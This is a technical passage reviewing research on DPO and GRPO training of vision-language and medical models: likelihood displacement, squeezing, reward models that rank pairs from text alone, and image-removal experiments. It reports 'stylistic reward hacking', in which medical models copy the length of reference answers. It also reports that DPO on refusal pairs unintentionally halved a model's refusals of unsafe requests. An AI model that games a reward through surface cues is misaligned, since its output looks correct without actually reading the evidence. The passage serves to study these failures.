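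How strongly the reference favours the rejected answer matters as much as how often it does. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's original answers with the model's own and found that the on-policy gaps were closer to zero on average and less spread out. In the earlier chest X-ray pair, the reference favours the rejected answer by only 1. By the time the model gives both answers equal probability, the margin is 0.1 and the weight is still 0.475, so premature satisfaction hardly matters.

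Corrected answers probably make pessimistic pairs more frequent but milder. The reference will often prefer the model's own rejected answer to the correction, but the two share most of their words. Answers from another model or a medical report can differ much more. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) raises this problem for staged multimodal training with a fixed reference. If the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −80 and training raises it to −40, that change alone adds 4 to the margin when $\beta$ is 0.1. The weight is then 0.018, even though the answer is still extremely unlikely. The method starts each stage with the latest model as its reference, which resets the margin to zero.

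### Likelihood displacement

DPO rewards a wider gap between two answers, and the gap can widen while both answers become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −20 to −25 and that of the rejected answer from −22 to −60. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is

$$0.1\times(-25+20)-0.1\times(-60+22)=-0.5+3.8=3.3$$

The loss drops from 0.693 to 0.036, and the pair counts as correct in the reward accuracy, even though the chosen answer is now about 148 times less likely than before training.

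Several groups had reported this effect before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the two answers lose must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they are paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

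They produced the catastrophic form in a very small experiment. They used DPO to train each model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement and required a single-token answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The experiment had no long answers or conflicting training examples, so neither can explain this result.

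A language model computes a hidden vector from the preceding context and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. When the chosen and rejected answers are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector has a positive inner product with that direction.

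In a made-up example, the chosen token "No" has the vector (−2, 0), the rejected token "Never" has (−3, 1) and "Yes" has (2, 0). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, −1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the score of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. Here "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving away from it also means moving towards "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which tends to help the chosen token. Displacement happens when the movement of the hidden vector outweighs that help.

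#### Words that both answers contain

In longer answers, words that appear in both the chosen and rejected answers also affect training. If both answers start with the same words, the gradients from that opening cancel exactly, because the model gives it the same probability in both. After the answers diverge, training pushes the probability of a shared word up where it occurs in the chosen answer and down where it occurs in the rejected one. Each push also affects the same word elsewhere, in proportion to the similarity of the hidden vectors at the two places. If "lobe" occurs once in the chosen answer and three times in the rejected answer, in similar contexts, the three downward pushes can outweigh the upward one.

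Razin and colleagues turn a more general version of this into a score. Add up the hidden vectors at every position of the chosen answer to get $S^+$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $S^-$. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The researchers tested this on text models by sorting preference pairs by score and running DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the groups' order by score exactly matched their order by displacement. The chosen answers lost probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained it in the groups with the lowest.

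Earlier research had linked displacement to pairs with few edits, but when Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs by edit distance, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group. Edit distance therefore did not predict displacement, and a lightly edited pair does not necessarily lead to it. When only "left" and "right" differ, the result depends largely on how the model represents those two words.

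Pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected answer increases the first term of the score. Medical pairs that set a short reference against a long model output have the same length imbalance. By this account, they risk causing displacement as well as the length shortcut, though the score comes from text-only experiments.

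Displacement can occur even with on-policy pairs. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were already refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. Its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training on image descriptions could carry a similar risk when both answers in a pair are correct and nearly equivalent, because the lost probability could go to a wrong answer.

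### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace the lost probability to the downward push on the rejected answer. When an update lowers the log-probability of a token $y^-$, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities:

$$\Delta z_i\propto p_i\ \ (i\neq y^-),\qquad \Delta z_{y^-}\propto-(1-p_{y^-})$$

The most likely of the other tokens gains most. If one token dominates, even tokens that the update does not target can lose probability to it. The table follows a made-up vocabulary of three tokens through a single large update:

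| Update | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push C down | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| Push A down | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Push B up and C down | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.003 |

Training against the unlikely token C lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but it also cuts B's probability by more than half and raises A's by 0.056. Training against the likely token A has no such side effect. Ren and Sutherland call the first result the squeezing effect. It is one reason they expect problems with off-policy pairs, whose rejected answers the model would rarely have written.

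Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in text models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with off-policy DPO on 5,000 examples. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both and several unrelated texts, and all of them became less likely. The probability had moved to the model's top predictions. At each position of the chosen answer, they took the token the model rated most likely given the preceding words. The total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). Such tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland expect the effect to reinforce whatever bias the model began with. In a vision-language model, that bias could be a tendency to guess from the language prior.

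DPO always pushes the chosen answer up while pushing the rejected one down. When both pushes act on the same hidden vector, the squeezing cancels and the chosen token B gains probability, as the last row of the table shows. Razin and colleagues prove that in Ren and Sutherland's simple setting, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden vector, the chosen answer can never lose probability. They conclude that squeezing alone cannot explain displacement.

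Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), accepts the point for a single step but argues that the effect builds up over many. The pushes fully cancel only at the first token, where both answers have the same context. After that, the contexts diverge and the cancellation weakens. An upward push mostly raises the probability of a few similar answers, while downward pushes on many different answers all add probability to the same dominant tokens. In a test with 16 tokens and random sequences, equal numbers of upward and downward pushes still made the predictions more concentrated. Random sequences contain no real preferences, so the test shows that the cancellation is incomplete but not how much squeezing to expect in practice.

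The two explanations are compatible. Similar hidden vectors within a pair can lower an answer's probability, and rejected answers elsewhere in the dataset can lower it further.

### Too small and too large at once

Saturation makes gradients too small, while the squeezing effect comes from gradients that are too large. Both can occur in the same pair because its gradient is the product of the weight and the bracketed term. Saturation shrinks the weight, and an unlikely rejected answer makes the bracketed term large, because the log-probability of a token with probability 0.01 responds far more strongly to changes in the scores than that of a token with probability 0.9.

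The weight also falls slowly when measured in log-probability. With $\beta=0.1$, a rejected answer that loses 20 log units becomes almost 500 million times less likely, but this raises the margin by only 2 and leaves the weight at 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value. Training therefore keeps suppressing an answer that the model would practically never give. Later in training the signal does fade, because the weight keeps shrinking exponentially as the margin grows, while there is a limit to how strongly each token's log-probability can respond to the scores.

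Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply this reasoning to vision-language models. They locate the problem in pairs with $\sigma(M)$ between 0.8 and 0.99 (margins of 1.4 to 4.6 and weights of 0.2 to 0.01), where the rejected answer is already easy to reject but the gradient has not yet vanished. They expect the problem to be worse at a high $\beta$, because $\beta$ multiplies the gradient. That is true at a given margin, but a low $\beta$ lets the rejected answer fall much further before the margin leaves this range. With $\beta=0.5$, the same drop of 20 log units gives a margin of 10 and a weight of 0.00005.

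A text margin of 4 falls inside that range. The weight of 0.018 scales the pair's whole gradient, so it cannot improve the ratio between the useful part, which depends on the image, and the useless part, which suppresses an answer that is already very unlikely. The total across a dataset can still matter, since 5,000 pairs at this weight count as much as 180 fresh pairs. If the thesis is right that downward pushes reinforce one another, they may add up across the dataset while the image-related gradients, which differ from picture to picture, partly cancel. Nobody has derived that last step for images, and it would need direct measurement.

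### Groups without a signal in GRPO

GRPO has no fixed pairs and no margin to saturate, but its signal depends on differences within a group. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. Substituting the advantages into the basic policy gradient, before any clipping or penalty, gives

$$g=s\,\big(\bar\psi_{\text{correct}}-\bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\big),\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G}\big(1-\tfrac{k}{G}\big)}$$

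Here $\bar\psi$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct or the wrong answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The form resembles DPO in that it multiplies a contrast between good and bad answers by a weight. With four correct answers out of eight the weight is 0.5, and with seven it is 0.33. With eight or none it is 0, which gives a zero-advantage group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that the size of the gradient scales with the standard deviation of the rewards.

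Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled answer to a given question is correct. If the samples are independent, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two events exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{zero advantage})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) states the same result under the same assumptions. For groups of eight:

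| Chance of a correct answer | All correct | All wrong | Zero-advantage groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.430 | under 0.001 | 43.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.663 | under 0.001 | 66.3% |
| 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.663 | 66.3% |

With eight samples per group, most groups have zero advantage once $p$ rises above about 0.92 or falls below about 0.08. Larger groups make this less common. At $p=0.95$, using sixteen samples instead of eight cuts the share of zero-advantage groups from 66 to 44 per cent, but doubles the number of answers to generate.

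An all-correct group is often harmless because the model has little left to learn from that question, but an all-wrong group leaves the model without guidance on a question it cannot answer. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes fixed advantages of +1 and −1 so that training on an all-wrong group still makes its answers less likely. In ordinary GRPO, a zero-advantage group affects training only through the penalty for leaving the reference model, if the developers use one. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens.

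Average accuracy poorly predicts the number of useful groups. If every question has $p=0.5$, fewer than one group in a hundred has zero advantage and therefore no reward gradient. If half have $p=0.95$ and half have $p=0.05$, average accuracy is still 50 per cent, but two thirds of the groups give no reward gradient.

A model that ignores the image can produce exactly this split. Suppose an opacity is in the left lung on half of a set of X-rays and in the right lung on the other half, and the model answers "left" 95 per cent of the time regardless of the scan. It is nearly always right on half the scans and nearly always wrong on the rest. In the groups that contain both answers, "left" earns the higher reward on some scans and "right" on others, so a fixed preference gains nothing on average and the remaining signal favours reading the scan. But two thirds of the groups contain only one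 answer and give no such signal, and if the model becomes certain of "left", the signal disappears from the other groups too.

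## Experiments that remove or swap the image

If preference training teaches a model to use its images, removing the images from the training data should make the trained model worse. Wang and colleagues, who proposed mDPO, tested this in June 2024. They trained two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B on the same 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of preferences over answers from twelve multimodal models. They used ordinary DPO for one copy and removed all the images for the other, which they call DPO (No Image). On MMHalBench, the copy trained without images scored about as well as the copy trained with them, or slightly better.

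The training images gave no measurable benefit for this model on this test. But DPO with images raised the MMHalBench score only from 2.11 to 2.28, and when training barely changes a model, runs with and without images will look alike whatever each of them learned. The comparison also covers only one small model, one dataset and one benchmark, and Wang and colleagues report no margin of error.

The two copies could also have similar scores without having learned the same thing. A direct test for unconditional preference would hold the two answers fixed, swap the image and check whether the margin changes. The paper's other evidence is indirect. Adding more training pairs raised mDPO's MMHalBench score but not DPO's.

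Removing the image at test time measures whether the finished model's answers depend on it. *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (2026) did this for a model that describes satellite and radar images. Two annotators rated 120 outputs from 30 matched image patches without knowing whether the model had received the image. With images, the share of physically plausible outputs was 0.893, both after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Without images, it fell to 0.321. The model still used its images after DPO, but the matching ratings provide no evidence that DPO increased its reliance on them.

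### Blind training in GRPO

*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, after replacing every picture with a blank one. Accuracy still rose on both the training and the test problems. It also rose when the training images gave incorrect information. Some gain is possible without seeing the diagram because geometry questions often state part of the problem in words, and a reward for correct answers can also improve reasoning that doesn't depend on the diagram.

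Models can also answer many ordinary training questions without the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* removed the images from free-form questions in ViRL39K, a dataset for reinforcement learning. Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B about half, though both scored zero without images on a separate test of visual grounding. On questions like those in ViRL39K, GRPO will often reward answers that did not need the image.

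For multiple-choice questions, the paper first subtracts what guessing would achieve. If $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with images and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of real accuracy that survives is

$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

If a model scores 50 per cent with images and 43 per cent without, it seems to keep 86 per cent of its accuracy. But if guessing alone gives 40 per cent, subtracting that from both scores lowers the figure to 30 per cent. A 3B model had almost the same uncorrected ratio on BLINK (0.83) and MathVerse (0.85), but its corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. Most of its score without images on BLINK therefore came from guessing, while the text of MathVerse's questions helped it much more.

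Swapping the input is harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), which studies models that take both images and audio, considered a GRPO reward that the model would earn only if swapping the relevant input reversed its preference between answers and swapping the irrelevant one did not. In a check before training, no completion would have earned the reward, because the model's preference after writing a completion depended far more on that text than on the image or audio. The model may still have used its inputs, since the final answer should follow the written reasoning if that reasoning correctly records what the image shows.

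### Reward models that hardly need the image

The strongest evidence that preference data contain text shortcuts comes from reward models. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B on three datasets. VLFeedback has GPT-4V's judgments of model answers, POVID makes its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into standard ones, and RLHF-V has human corrections. The researchers removed the images during training, during testing or both, and measured how often the reward model scored the chosen answer higher (in per cent):

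| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A reward model that never saw an image lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on average. A model trained with images and tested without them lost 2.8, so it too had learned to rank most pairs from their text. These reward models were not trained with DPO, but they learn from the same kind of pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so DPO can use the same text cues. A text-only margin of 1.77 with the correct sign on 85.5 per cent of pairs, as on RLHF-V, would cut the average DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.414.

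The RLHF-V figure is surprising, because light corrections should leave few differences in style. Length explains part of it, because the chosen answer is longer in 67.8 per cent of RLHF-V's pairs. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in each test set, text-only accuracy fell only slightly, so the wording must contain other cues. In POVID, the inserted hallucinations often add details beyond what was asked, and the reward model can learn to penalise such details even when they are true.

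Any sound general knowledge that a text-only model learns, such as which claims about a kitchen are usually true, should carry over to other datasets, but what the models learned mostly didn't. Reward models trained and tested with images averaged 91.4 per cent on held-out pairs from their own dataset and 68.1 per cent on the other two. The model trained on POVID ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly but only 47.8 per cent of the RLHF-V pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The amount of data explains little of the drop. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8 per cent on the other datasets, against 79.3 per cent for one trained on 79,000.

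Li and colleagues link these failures to the text shortcut. On unfamiliar datasets, the reward models trained with images were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model ranked wrongly than on pairs it ranked correctly. Some of this gap would appear without any shortcut, because both kinds of model tend to get hard or mislabelled pairs wrong. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the models often failed to use the image to correct what the text implied.

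#### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot solve

Their remedy is to train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and use it to find the pairs that need the image. Each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ are the losses of the text-only and main models on that pair. Suppose the main model's loss is 0.5. If the text-only model finds the pair easy and has a loss of 0.05, the weight is 0.09. If it gets the pair wrong and has a loss of 2, the weight is 0.8. The gradient treats $w$ as a constant, so the main model cannot lower its loss by changing the weight.

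The weight $w$ slows the learning of a text cue by reducing the influence of the pairs it is learned from. It cannot restore the signal from a pair that the main model has already learned to rank by its text, because that pair's gradient has already shrunk and $w$, which is never more than 1, cannot enlarge it. The weight can also be high for a mislabelled pair, since the text-only model is likely to get that pair wrong.

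The method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on familiar ones from 91.4 to 90.2. It also improved smaller reward models by 6.4 points at two billion parameters and 6.8 at four billion.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to select from 64 answers that InternVL2-8B had generated for each question, which is closer to how developers use them. The ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V ranked 87 per cent of its own held-out pairs correctly, but selecting answers with it lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, from 43.4 without selection to 39.9. Selecting with the reweighted model raised the score to 44.5. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* likewise found that higher accuracy on preference benchmarks need not lead to better selection. However, the ordinary reward model trained on VLFeedback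 improved scores on all three benchmarks on which Li and colleagues tested it, and reweighting improved them a little further.

### Swapping one slide for another

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Pair-DPO, compared real pairs of pathology slides with edited ones. The slides in each real pair show opposite findings, while each edited pair contains a slide and a copy of it without the relevant tissue tiles.

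They measured the results on real pairs of slides with opposite findings. Paired sensitivity is the average distance between the model's answer probabilities on the two slides $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{Sens}=\text{mean over pairs of }\sum_{y}\big|\,p_\theta(y\mid A,q)-p_\theta(y\mid B,q)\,\big|$$

The distance runs from 0 to 2. If a model gives "present" a probability of 0.60 on one slide and 0.55 on the other, and the rest goes to "absent", the distance is 0.10. A model can also react to staining or noise, so Zhang and colleagues report directional accuracy too. This measure uses only pairs where the model gives the two slides different answers and one of those answers is correct for $A$. Directional accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives that correct answer to $A$ rather than to $B$. If the changes in answer were unrelated to the correct answer, the score would be 50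 per cent.

All runs started from the same fine-tuned model and lasted 2,000 steps. In mixed training, 26 per cent of the steps used slide pairs and the rest used ordinary questions. In pairs-only training, every step used the pair loss alone. The last column gives evidence-weighted accuracy, which is high only when a model is accurate and also does better with the slide than without it. The brackets hold 95 per cent confidence intervals:

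| Training | Paired sensitivity | Directional accuracy, % | Evidence-weighted accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.072 (0.067–0.080) | 59.1 (51.9–66.1) | 12.70 (9.91–15.49) |
| Ordinary questions, no pair loss | 0.084 (0.080–0.088) | 60.5 (55.4–66.4) | 12.55 (9.70–14.80) |
| Mixed, edited pairs | 0.090 (0.085–0.096) | 60.7 (54.5–67.0) | 13.94 (10.98–16.91) |
| Mixed, real pairs | 0.108 (0.102–0.114) | 65.5 (60.8–70.2) | 15.29 (12.38–18.21) |
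| Edited pairs only | 0.067 (0.062–0.073) | 57.7 (50.0–65.1) | 13.88 (11.13–16.63) |
| Real pairs only | 0.190 (0.180–0.202) | 64.8 (61.2–68.4) | 16.69 (13.96–19.43) |

Real pairs raised sensitivity more than edited pairs did in both kinds of training, and the intervals are far apart. The absolute effect is small, however. Swapping a slide for one with the opposite finding moved 3.6 percentage points of probability between answers in the starting model and 9.5 in the best run (half the distance in each case). Even a perfect reader would not change its answer on every pair, because the labelled finding is not always on the slide.

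It is much less certain that the model became better at using the slide. Evidence-weighted accuracy ranges from 12.70 for the starting model to 16.69 for real pairs alone, but the intervals all overlap, as do those for directional accuracy. Overlap doesn't rule out a difference, especially since every run answered the same test questions, but Zhang and colleagues report no paired comparison that could settle it. When training used real pairs alone instead of the mix, the model's answers changed more (sensitivity rose from 0.108 to 0.190), but the changes were no more likely to be in the right direction (directional accuracy stayed at about 65 per cent).

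The sensitivity measure also favours Pair-DPO, because the method trains on the same kind of pair that the test uses. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of the pair loss to give high sensitivity on validation data without lowering accuracy.

### Whether models learn the edits

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models trained on edited pairs learn to detect the deletions instead of examining the tissue. Sensitivity fell from 0.090 with mixed training to 0.067 with edited pairs alone, and they take this as a sign that more training on edited pairs strengthens the shortcut.

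There is no good evidence that the edited pairs made the model less sensitive than it was before, because the interval for 0.067 overlaps the starting model's. Switching from mixed to pairs-only training also removed the ordinary questions, which had raised sensitivity from 0.072 to 0.084 by themselves. Adding edited pairs to those questions raised it only to 0.090, again with overlapping intervals. A simpler reading is that edited pairs taught the model almost nothing about real slides in either setting.

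Editing artefacts are one possible cause. Another is that removing necrotic tissue takes away the evidence for "present" without showing the model what tissue without necrosis looks like. A model could correctly learn that the evidence is missing and still not learn to tell slides with necrosis from slides without it. Removing tiles unrelated to the finding would test the artefact explanation. If the model had learned to detect deletions, it would lower the answer's probability about as much as when the relevant tiles were removed.

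Edited images did better on ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of rejected image in mDPO, and the "no image term" row shows the same method without any image comparison:

| Rejected image | MMHalBench score (higher is better) | Object HalBench CHAIRs, % |
|---|---|---|
| No image term | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| Unrelated image | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| 0–20% crop | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| 20–50% crop | 2.92 | 33.7 |

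An unrelated image gave three quarters of the best gain on MMHalBench but did not improve CHAIRs. Wang and colleagues conclude that unrelated images are too easy to recognise, which agrees with the theory that a model will use any visible difference that lowers the loss. The crops reduced false object mentions much more. They may have worked better than the edited slides because a cropped photograph still looks like a photograph. Masks, such as those Feng and colleagues use in PEA-DPO, are more conspicuous.

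### The same loss on photographs

Zhang and colleagues also applied Pair-DPO to eight vision-language models on NaturalBench, a benchmark in which each question is paired with two photographs that have different correct answers. They trained on 1,886 pairs and tested on 1,182 pairs whose images did not appear in training. Group accuracy groups two questions about the same two photographs and counts the group as correct only if all four answers are right. A model that ignores the images gets half the individual answers right but scores zero on group accuracy.

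Compared with the original models, Pair-DPO raised group accuracy by 6.33 to 13.85 percentage points. Most of that came from training on the NaturalBench questions at all. A control with the same data and number of steps, but only ordinary supervised training, gained 5.07 to 9.97 points. The pair loss added between 0.06 and 4.28 points to that. Four of the eight models show the range:

| Model | Group accuracy, %: original | Control | Pair-DPO | Sensitivity: original | Control | Pair-DPO |
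|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 14.53 | 24.10 | 28.38 | 0.710 | 0.895 | 1.062 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.38 | 18.35 | 21.03 | 0.430 | 0.728 | 0.908 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.26 | 38.86 | 39.83 | 1.129 | 1.184 | 1.277 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.11 | 37.38 | 37.44 | 1.081 | 1.135 | 1.241 |

Pair-DPO beat the control by only 0.17 to 1.65 points on individual questions. Its group accuracy was the best of the five training methods on five models and second best on the other three, but its intervals overlapped those of every alternative. The gain in sensitivity is better supported. Sensitivity was 6 to 25 per cent higher than the control's, and the intervals did not overlap on six of the eight models.

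Sensitivity can rise without a rise in accuracy because it is calculated from probabilities, while accuracy depends only on final answers. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on both photographs of a yes/no pair, its sensitivity is 0.8. If both probabilities rise to 0.9, sensitivity doubles to 1.6, but the answers stay the same. This may have happened with InternVL3.5-8B, whose sensitivity rose clearly above the control's while its group accuracy hardly changed.

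The control's strong result suggests that the choice of data matters more here than the choice of loss. Each question comes with two photographs that have opposite answers, so a model that always gives the same answer to a question is right only half the time. To do better, it has to use the image, even under ordinary supervised training. Another comparison supports this. When the researchers replaced the opposite photograph with a retrieved similar one, whose correct answer might be the same, group accuracy fell below the control on seven of the eight models.

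### Guesses from the typical scene

Removing a single object from an image can show whether a model infers it from the rest of the scene. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an object detector to find everyday objects in photographs and masked them until the detector no longer found them. They then had a vision-language model describe each masked photograph ten times. If at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object, they called the photograph a hallucination-inducing image for that model.

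The guesses followed the scene. Models tended to report a sink in a bathroom, a boat at a waterfront and a train on a railway. Yang and colleagues collected about 800 images that misled all the models they had used for selection, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, into a benchmark. It measures how often a model claims to see the masked object, either when asked directly or in a free description:

| Model | Direct question, % | Description, % |
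|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| after mDPO | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| after HII-DPO with random masks | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| after HII-DPO | 28.1 | 18.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| after ordinary DPO | 46.2 | 35.0 |
| after mDPO | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| after HII-DPO | 43.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6 | 47.0 |
| after HII-DPO | 2.2 | 17.4 |

The original models' rates are high because Yang and colleagues kept only images that had misled those models. The rates therefore do not measure how often models guess on ordinary photographs. Retraining would probably lower the rates somewhat even if it only changed which images misled the model.

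Qwen2.5-VL-7B rarely claimed to see the missing object when asked about it directly, but mentioned it in almost half its descriptions. Yang and colleagues suspect that errors build up over a long answer. The model may have enough visual information to reject the object but still follow the language prior when it describes the scene. However, the correct answer to every direct question is "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would also do well.

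Ordinary DPO cut the 13B model's rate in descriptions from 67.9 to 35.0 per cent, doing better than mDPO on this measure. The training data differed, so this result doesn't fairly compare the two losses, but it shows that ordinary DPO can reduce guesses of this kind.

HII-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss on masked images. Each pair has the same masked image and preceding text, but two possible next sentences. The rejected sentence mentions something the detector cannot find in the image, and the chosen one does not. Because both sentences share an image, the mask alone does not identify the chosen one. But part of the margin still depends only on the text, so if rejected sentences often mention sinks, the model can lower the loss by mentioning sinks less often for all images.

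Yang and colleagues split the odds that a model claims an object is present into visual evidence and a language prior, and note that training can work by strengthening the first or weakening the second. Their benchmark cannot separate these two effects because the object is always masked. Adding the unmasked originals would show whether the trained model still mentions the object when it is visible.

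The choice of which objects to mask accounts for only part of the improvement. When random objects were masked instead of those the model was likely to imagine, the 7B model's hallucination rate in descriptions still fell from 68.6 to 37.2 per cent, about 63 per cent of the full improvement.

Yang and colleagues also added image-contrast pairs, with the masked photographs as the rejected images, to the training data of SENTINEL, an existing preference method. The rate in descriptions fell from 38.8 per cent with SENTINEL alone to 8.6 per cent. Since both the training pairs and the benchmark contain masks, the model could have learned to give cautious answers whenever it detects one. This cannot fully explain the improvement, because CHAIRs on unmasked photographs also fell, from 5.5 to 1.5 per cent. But accuracy on VQAv2, a general question-answering test, dropped from 78.4 to 77.0 per cent,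 and Yang and colleagues observe that this kind of training makes models' answers shorter and less likely to describe details. They attribute this to the image-contrast loss penalising the whole chosen answer on the masked photograph, including the parts that are still true of it.

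## Experiments on how the preference pairs are made

Researchers can also keep the images and change how they write the two answers. The model can lower the loss by learning any difference between chosen and rejected answers that recurs across the dataset, such as length, format or author. Such a difference is usually easier to learn than whether an answer matches the image, because it pushes the parameters in the same direction in every pair, while the correct answer changes from image to image.

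### A short reference against a long answer

Suppose a scan shows an opacity in the left lower lobe. The chosen answer is a radiologist's note, "Left lower lobe". The rejected answer, written by the model, is several sentences long. It describes the opacity well and suggests causes, but places it in the right lower lobe.

Before training, the model almost never answers with a bare phrase. It gives the short answer a log-probability of −14, made up of −9 for starting that way, −1 for "left" (a probability of 37 per cent, against 63 for "right") and −4 for the remaining words and for stopping there. Now suppose training teaches the model to be brief and nothing else. Starting with a bare phrase now costs 0.5 and finishing it another 0.5, while "left" still costs 1. The short answer has gained 12. The long answer has lost 0.9, because its opening has become less likely. With $\beta=0.1$ the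 margin is

$$0.1\times(12+0.9)=1.29$$

The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.243, and the pair counts as correct in the reward accuracy. But when the model gives a short answer about this scan, it still outputs "right" 63 per cent of the time.

Learning the correct side would have reduced the loss by less. If the probability of "left" rises from 37 to 99 per cent in both contexts, the log-probability of the short answer rises by 1.0 and that of the long one falls by 4.1. That gives a margin of 0.51 and a loss of 0.47.

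If the chosen answer is a minimal edit of the model's own text, with "right" replaced by "left", learning to be brief no longer widens the margin much, because it makes both answers less likely by about the same amount. Most of the margin then has to come from which side the answer names. The model could still learn a fixed preference for "left", but only if "left" is the chosen side more often than "right".

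As early as 2023, *Beyond Hallucinations* warned that DPO might learn differences in style instead of the difference between true and hallucinated descriptions. To prevent this, it used GPT-4 to rewrite both answers in the same style. Rewriting removes the stylistic cue, but it can also leave the model training on two answers that it would rarely have written itself.

### The diagnosis in medical models

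Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues (June 2026) use the term "stylistic reward hacking" for the medical failure described at the start, in which models copied the length of the reference answers. On-policy pairs, which kept the model's own style, reduced the effect.

Their examples include a DPO-trained model that answers "No" where the model without DPO training wrote several sentences. The "No" corrected a mistake on a question about lung consolidation, but it replaced a correct "yes" on a question about whether the angles between the diaphragm and ribs looked normal, so shorter answers can be either more or less accurate.

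The researchers also compared three ways of writing the pairs on two sets of questions about radiology images, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Only the pairs differed, and the loss stayed the same. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with closed questions (such as yes/no) separate from open ones:

| Pairs | SLAKE closed | SLAKE open | VQA-RAD closed | VQA-RAD open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style not controlled | 73.63 | 47.77 | 70.88 | 38.94 |
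| Reference style | 80.76 | 52.36 | 73.56 | 44.21 |
| Model's style, minimal edits | 79.40 | 55.38 | 71.65 | 39.47 |

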